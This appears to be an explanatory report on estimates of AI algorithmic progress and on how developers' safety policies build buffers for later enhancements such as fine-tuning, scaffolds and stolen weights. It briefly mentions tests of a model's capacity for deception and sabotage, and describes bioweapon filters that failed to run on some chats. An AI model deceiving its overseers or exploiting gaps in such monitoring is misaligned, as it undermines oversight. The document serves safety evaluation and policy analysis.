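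Distillation from larger models helps explain the highest figures. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. This apparent 33-fold saving disappears if we count the compute used to train the teacher. A developer can distill a stronger model only after someone has trained it, so MIRI calls its estimate the rate of "catch-up", meaning how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. The estimate doesn't measure how quickly the best models improve.

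Distillation can't explain everything, because Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models and still got figures of up to 50. Their method assumes

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the slope of the scaling curve and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average slope was 0.168. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But they estimated the slope from only three families of Llama models, which give factors of 5, 4 and 20 when used separately. As with the compute-equivalent gain, a small error in the slope has a large effect.

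MIRI's lines have a similar weakness because each is based on only a few models. Epoch AI notes that one of them implies a 30,000-fold fall per year. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction repeated every month for a year, the factor would be 5¹², or about 240 million. The figures of 16 and 60 differ because they come from averaging the same lines in two ways, and the median is less sensitive to such extremes.

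Familiarity with the benchmarks probably inflates the estimates too, by an unknown amount. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same preparation, the rise since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute shrank about sixfold. If developers took two years to adopt task training that lowers the compute needed on a benchmark by a factor of 23, that alone would make efficiency on the benchmark appear to improve almost fivefold a year. The estimate of 3 from text prediction avoids this problem. Epoch AI thinks that correcting for benchmark targeting should lower the other estimates only slightly, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

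Leaked test questions seem to matter less, at least on AIME 2025. Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked whether models released after that test did better on it than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small advantage that could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

Even the lowest estimate may mislead about where the progress comes from. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain from 2017 to 2023 to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data, both of which help more as compute grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that, of the 6,930-fold gain they could account for between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of about 2.6 didn't depend on scale, or about 9% a year. Efficiency might therefore improve by much less than a factor of 3 a year if developers stopped increasing training compute.

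A small-scale example also suggests a modest rate of progress. Nanochat, a recent open training program, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) offers a guess at the breakdown, with cheaper hardware accounting for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5 and more efficient use of the chips for 2.5. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Nanochat may understate progress at the frontier, since some new methods help only large models.

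The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves only about threefold a year after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware. That estimate is for running models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the improvement mainly to distillation into smaller models.

The stable boundaries that Zhang, Jin and colleagues found seem to conflict with all but the slowest of these rates. If the score attainable with a given amount of compute stays the same, the compute needed for that score isn't falling. But most of their checks compared one quarter with the next, and even if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, it falls by a factor of only 1.3 in a quarter. Many of the newer entries were also fine-tunes of older base models, including 197 versions of Llama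 3 8B in early 2025, so they can't show any improvement in pre-training. The leaderboard's multiple-choice format also hides much of the benefit of reasoning training.

The ranges in the table overlap so much that the estimates barely contradict one another. A forecaster can narrow the choice by deciding what to predict. For pre-training alone, a factor of 3 a year is the best-supported figure. Epoch AI's factor of 10 is a reasonable guess for training as a whole, while MIRI's 16 to 60 applies only to matching an existing model.

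## Safety rules that allow for later enhancements

A developer usually tests a model for dangerous skills before releasing it, and people then use it for months or years. During that time the developer may fine-tune it again, customers may build better scaffolds around it, and anyone who has downloaded or stolen its parameters can train it further. A low score on a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, is therefore only a lower bound on what it may later be able to do.

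Many organisations that can't afford to train a frontier model can afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A fine-tune that used 1% as much compute would have cost about $500,000, and one that used 0.001%, like the cheapest in their survey, would have cost about $500.

### Better tests and a safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous skills with the best enhancements currently available. Because better ones may follow, they also suggest a safety buffer, in which the developer adds protections or restricts the release while the model's score is still some way below the dangerous level.

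Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could complete 80% of a set of tasks, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 percentage points to its score. To allow for later enhancements that raise the score by as much, a developer would act when the model reaches 60%.

A developer can also create the buffer by setting a low pass mark. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and the threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the low pass mark allows for a user who keeps trying and can recognise a good answer. It does not account for a technique that lets the model do a task it has never completed.

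Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need less testing and a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can analyse inputs and outputs, limit how often each person uses it, and withdraw a feature that makes a risky enhancement possible. It loses these controls once someone else has the parameters.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

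Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The early rules for testing included a sixfold buffer and 1% of compute for elicitation, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

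The sixfold buffer had to cover larger training runs as well as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds. Anthropic tested again after each fourfold increase in effective compute, so longer training alone could take up a factor of 4 between tests. That left a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for the other improvements, while most gains in the survey were above 5.

A buffer measured in compute also protects least where scaling curves are flat. On GSM8K, ten times the compute added about 29 points to PaLM's score, so a sixfold buffer would have covered a gain of about 23 points. Minerva's extra training added 12 points to the smallest model, well within that buffer. On MATH, ten times the compute added only 4 points, so the same buffer would have covered 3 points, far less than the nearly 13 that the extra training added.

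The elicitation figure was about equal to the compute that the survey found a typical fine-tune needs. It would be too low to reproduce the reasoning training of later models. For DeepSeek-R1, that training took an estimated 20% as much compute as pre-training.

Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways the company had fallen short. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. That may be right, since many models in 2024 reasoned in writing without a special prompt. Still, it was odd to leave out chain-of-thought prompting, which had tripled the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K two years earlier.

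It said it abandoned the number because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict the right buffer. It had relied on rough predictions instead, which it considered safe while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might later need quantitative ones.

### When to test again

The next versions replaced the fixed buffer with rules about when to test and what the tests had to show. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 to February 2026, either of two changes required a new round of comprehensive tests:

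- a fourfold increase in effective compute on tasks related to the risks, or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so the measure left out improvements made afterwards. The company tracked those by calendar time because, the policy said, "we do not yet have a metric to estimate the impact". A model could therefore have 3.9 times the effective compute and five months of enhancements without requiring new tests, even though the two together might be equivalent to much more than a fourfold increase in effective compute.

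In the comprehensive tests, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It used "widely accessible" to mean techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so they tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

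The testers also had to informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round. Anthropic said that it left headroom in case someone modified or stole the model in the months after testing, but that estimating these effects was "very difficult given the state of research today". If it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

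Anthropic also used an easier skill as an early warning. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. To rule that out, Anthropic only had to show that the model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This buffer doesn't have to be converted into compute, but it fails if an enhancement improves the harder skill first, or if the model gains both skills at the same time.

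### Forecasting later gains

To choose the size of a buffer, a developer needs to know how much a fixed model will gain from techniques invented after its release. Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate this for SaferAI, mainly with leaked and openly released models in mind.

They started from the survey's gains and lowered many of them to represent an average task instead of the benchmark that suited the technique best. For example, they estimated WebGPT's gain at about 20 for question answering, but treated question answering as only two-fifths of the tasks they cared about, so they lowered the gain to 8. They then used their formula for overlap to combine the gains available at each date, and fitted a line through the totals. The combined gain grew about tenfold a year.

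That rate depends on the exponent in the formula, which is a guess. A lower exponent means that techniques add less to one another. The first two columns of the table show how the growth varies with the exponent. The other two columns are calculated from these, assuming no further pre-training.

| Exponent | Growth in a year | Growth in six months | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
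| 0.3 | 4× | 2.0× | 16 months |
| 0.45 | 6× | 2.5× | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 10× | 3.2× | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 40× | 6.3× | 6 months |

On the central estimate, six months of enhancements add a factor of 3.2, close to Anthropic's other trigger of 4. A model could gain almost a factor of 13 (4 × 3.2) before either trigger required new tests. At a factor of 3 a year, which some forecasters take from Anthropic's informal estimate, a sixfold buffer would last about 20 months.

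Lifland and colleagues warn readers not to take their trend too seriously and mainly conclude that "current data is insufficient". They wanted to know how much a single model improves over time, but the published gains come from many different models. Few papers show what happens when someone keeps adding techniques to an old model, because researchers tend to move on to newer and larger ones.

Part of the growth also comes from using more compute for each answer. Lifland and colleagues meant to count only techniques that multiply inference compute by 100 or less, but their table includes a verifier at 200 times and LATS at about 160. The trend therefore overstates growth for an attacker with a fixed budget. But they probably also missed many techniques whose gains they couldn't calculate. They expected these errors to roughly cancel, but had no data to check this.

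The proposed experiments would keep the models fixed and use benchmarks that measure dangerous skills, or skills close to them, because a gain in school mathematics may be a poor guide to a gain in planning a cyberattack.

### Anthropic's policy in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when the policy page was updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). This version has no numerical buffer and does not require new tests after a set increase in effective compute.

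Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For some internal models, it has 30 days to do so.

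The reports include models already in use, so Anthropic has to reconsider each model at least twice a year and can then take account of new scaffolds and prompts. But the rules for extra analyses apply only to new models. If an outsider published a powerful technique for an existing model the day after a report, these rules would not require an update before the next report.

The main text has no separate rule on elicitation either. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, but says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. For models that could help design new biological or chemical weapons, the argument should probably cover even well-resourced groups and the "modification of models (including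 via stolen or modified model weights)". Later enhancements belong in such an argument. However, this is one of the policy's industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

Anthropic still uses effective compute in one definition, that of its threshold for automated research. It would consider the threshold met if, among other conditions, AI plausibly accounted for a doubling in the rate of progress. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold over a given period, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in the same period.

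Developers have good reason to give up fixed numbers. A developer that has to meet a sixfold buffer may work to satisfy an arbitrary figure, while experts making an argument can account for a new technique as soon as it appears. But fixed numbers make failures easier to see. Because its policy had specified a buffer, Anthropic could report in 2024 that its tests in one domain didn't establish it. Under the current policy, outsiders have to judge whether the whole argument is strong enough, often from a redacted version. Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review of its Risk Reports, but so far requires it only in certain cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

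### Elicitation rules at OpenAI and in the European Union

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to testing models at their highest settings, with the best available scaffolds, and in versions that rarely refuse. It adjusts the effort to the access users will have, so it would add fine-tuning if it planned to release a model's parameters. It also treats the results of any one round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capability.

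The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, scaffolds and more inference compute. They agree that this elicitation will match what people who might misuse the model could realistically do. They also agree to leave a safety margin, whose size they choose, for under-elicitation and for improvements made after the tests.

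Testing a model only with enhancements that a realistic attacker could use can require less than following Davidson and colleagues' advice to use the best ones available. AlphaCode solved many more problems when it could write a million programs for each one, but a small group of criminals might not be able to pay for that. The lower standard saves effort when the developer knows who the attackers are. It is riskier for a model whose parameters are public, because the developer can't know who will use it or how cheap the same technique will be in two years.

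### When someone else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model may create risks that the original developer never tested. Under the AI Act, such a company can become a provider with duties of its own. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this: the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

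Nearly all the enhancements in the survey fall far below this limit, since most of the fine-tunes took less than 1%. Even R1's reinforcement learning would have stayed under the limit if an outside company had done it, so an outsider could add reasoning training, with a gain of perhaps 10, without becoming the model's provider. The heaviest post-training of 2026, such as Cursor's, does exceed the limit, as it took more compute than the base model's pre-training.

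Davidson and colleagues made the same objection in 2023 to proposals for governing AI by monitoring large training runs. Such monitoring could identify the few companies that train frontier models, but it would miss low-compute enhancements, which many more people can make. They concluded that governments should extend the rules to cover enhancements and deployment.

The case for a compute rule is mainly practical. A company can estimate a fine-tune's compute before starting, but it may not know what new skills the model will gain until the fine-tuned model has been tested. A limit of 1% would give a provider's duties to many small companies that only adapt a model to their own documents or customer service. Most of them couldn't run a serious test for biological weapons risks, and most of their changes have nothing to do with such risks. A high limit leaves the testing to the original developer,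 who knows the model best and can test what fine-tuning would add.

That division makes sense only if the original developer's tests include enhancements that need little compute. The compute rule then covers large modifications, while the Code's elicitation duty and safety margin cover small ones. A fine-tune aimed at a dangerous skill could still be covered by neither if the original developer hadn't thought of it. A rule that also depended on the purpose of the training data, or on the modified model's test results, would catch more such cases but be harder to enforce.

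### What developers disclose

To judge whether a developer has elicited a model well, outsiders need to know what prompts and scaffold the developer used, how many tokens and attempts it allowed, and whether it fine-tuned the model or removed its tendency to refuse. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing scientific results rose from 51% to 95% with a different scaffold, so a low score means little without this information.

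Developers publish many of their results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and harmful behaviour in high-stakes settings. Overall, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model.

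This kind of comparison depends less on perfect elicitation than an absolute claim does, because a technique that improves the weaker model will often improve the stronger one too. Both models still need to be elicited equally well, since changing the scaffold can change which one scores higher. The comparison is also only as reassuring as the earlier assessment of the stronger model.

Anthropic has sometimes been frank about weak elicitation. Its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) relied partly on tests that suggested the model was poor at deception in complex tasks, but a heading in that part of the report reads "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities". This admission helps readers decide how much weight to give the tests, though they still can't tell how much higher the scores might have been with better elicitation.

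### How large the buffer should be

The strongest reason for a large buffer is that past trends leave out methods nobody has thought of yet. Lifland and colleagues' data end in October 2023, and OpenAI released o1 less than a year later. A roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training would have exceeded Anthropic's sixfold buffer by itself. Few outsiders could have done this training at first, but by early 2025 DeepSeek had published a working method and a model trained with it. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best models' time horizon rose from 2 hours to 14 with only a larger token budget, which any attacker with enough money can buy.

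However, a large buffer can make a developer restrict a model that would never become dangerous, which deprives people of its ordinary uses. If the developer has already tested the model with good prompts, tools and fine-tuning, there is less left for others to find. METR's work on scaffolds for GPT-4, for example, improved it only about as much as doubling its training compute would have. The survey's gains of 20 times or more mostly compare an enhanced model with a plain one, so they greatly overstate what an attacker could add to a model that was already tested this way.

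Monitoring can replace part of the buffer, but only if it works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had introduced the filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they didn't run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A developer that had reduced its buffer because it trusted those filters would have had less protection than it thought.

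The right size for the safety buffer depends on who controls the model. A developer that keeps the parameters on its own servers can test the model again when a new technique appears, and restrict it if necessary, so its buffer only has to cover enhancements made before the next test. On Lifland and colleagues' central trend, that means allowing for a factor of about 3 if it tests every six months. A developer that publishes the parameters can't take them back, so its buffer has to cover every enhancement people make for as long as they use the model. Over two years, the same trend would give a factor of 100, although diminishing returns would probably keep the real figure well below that.
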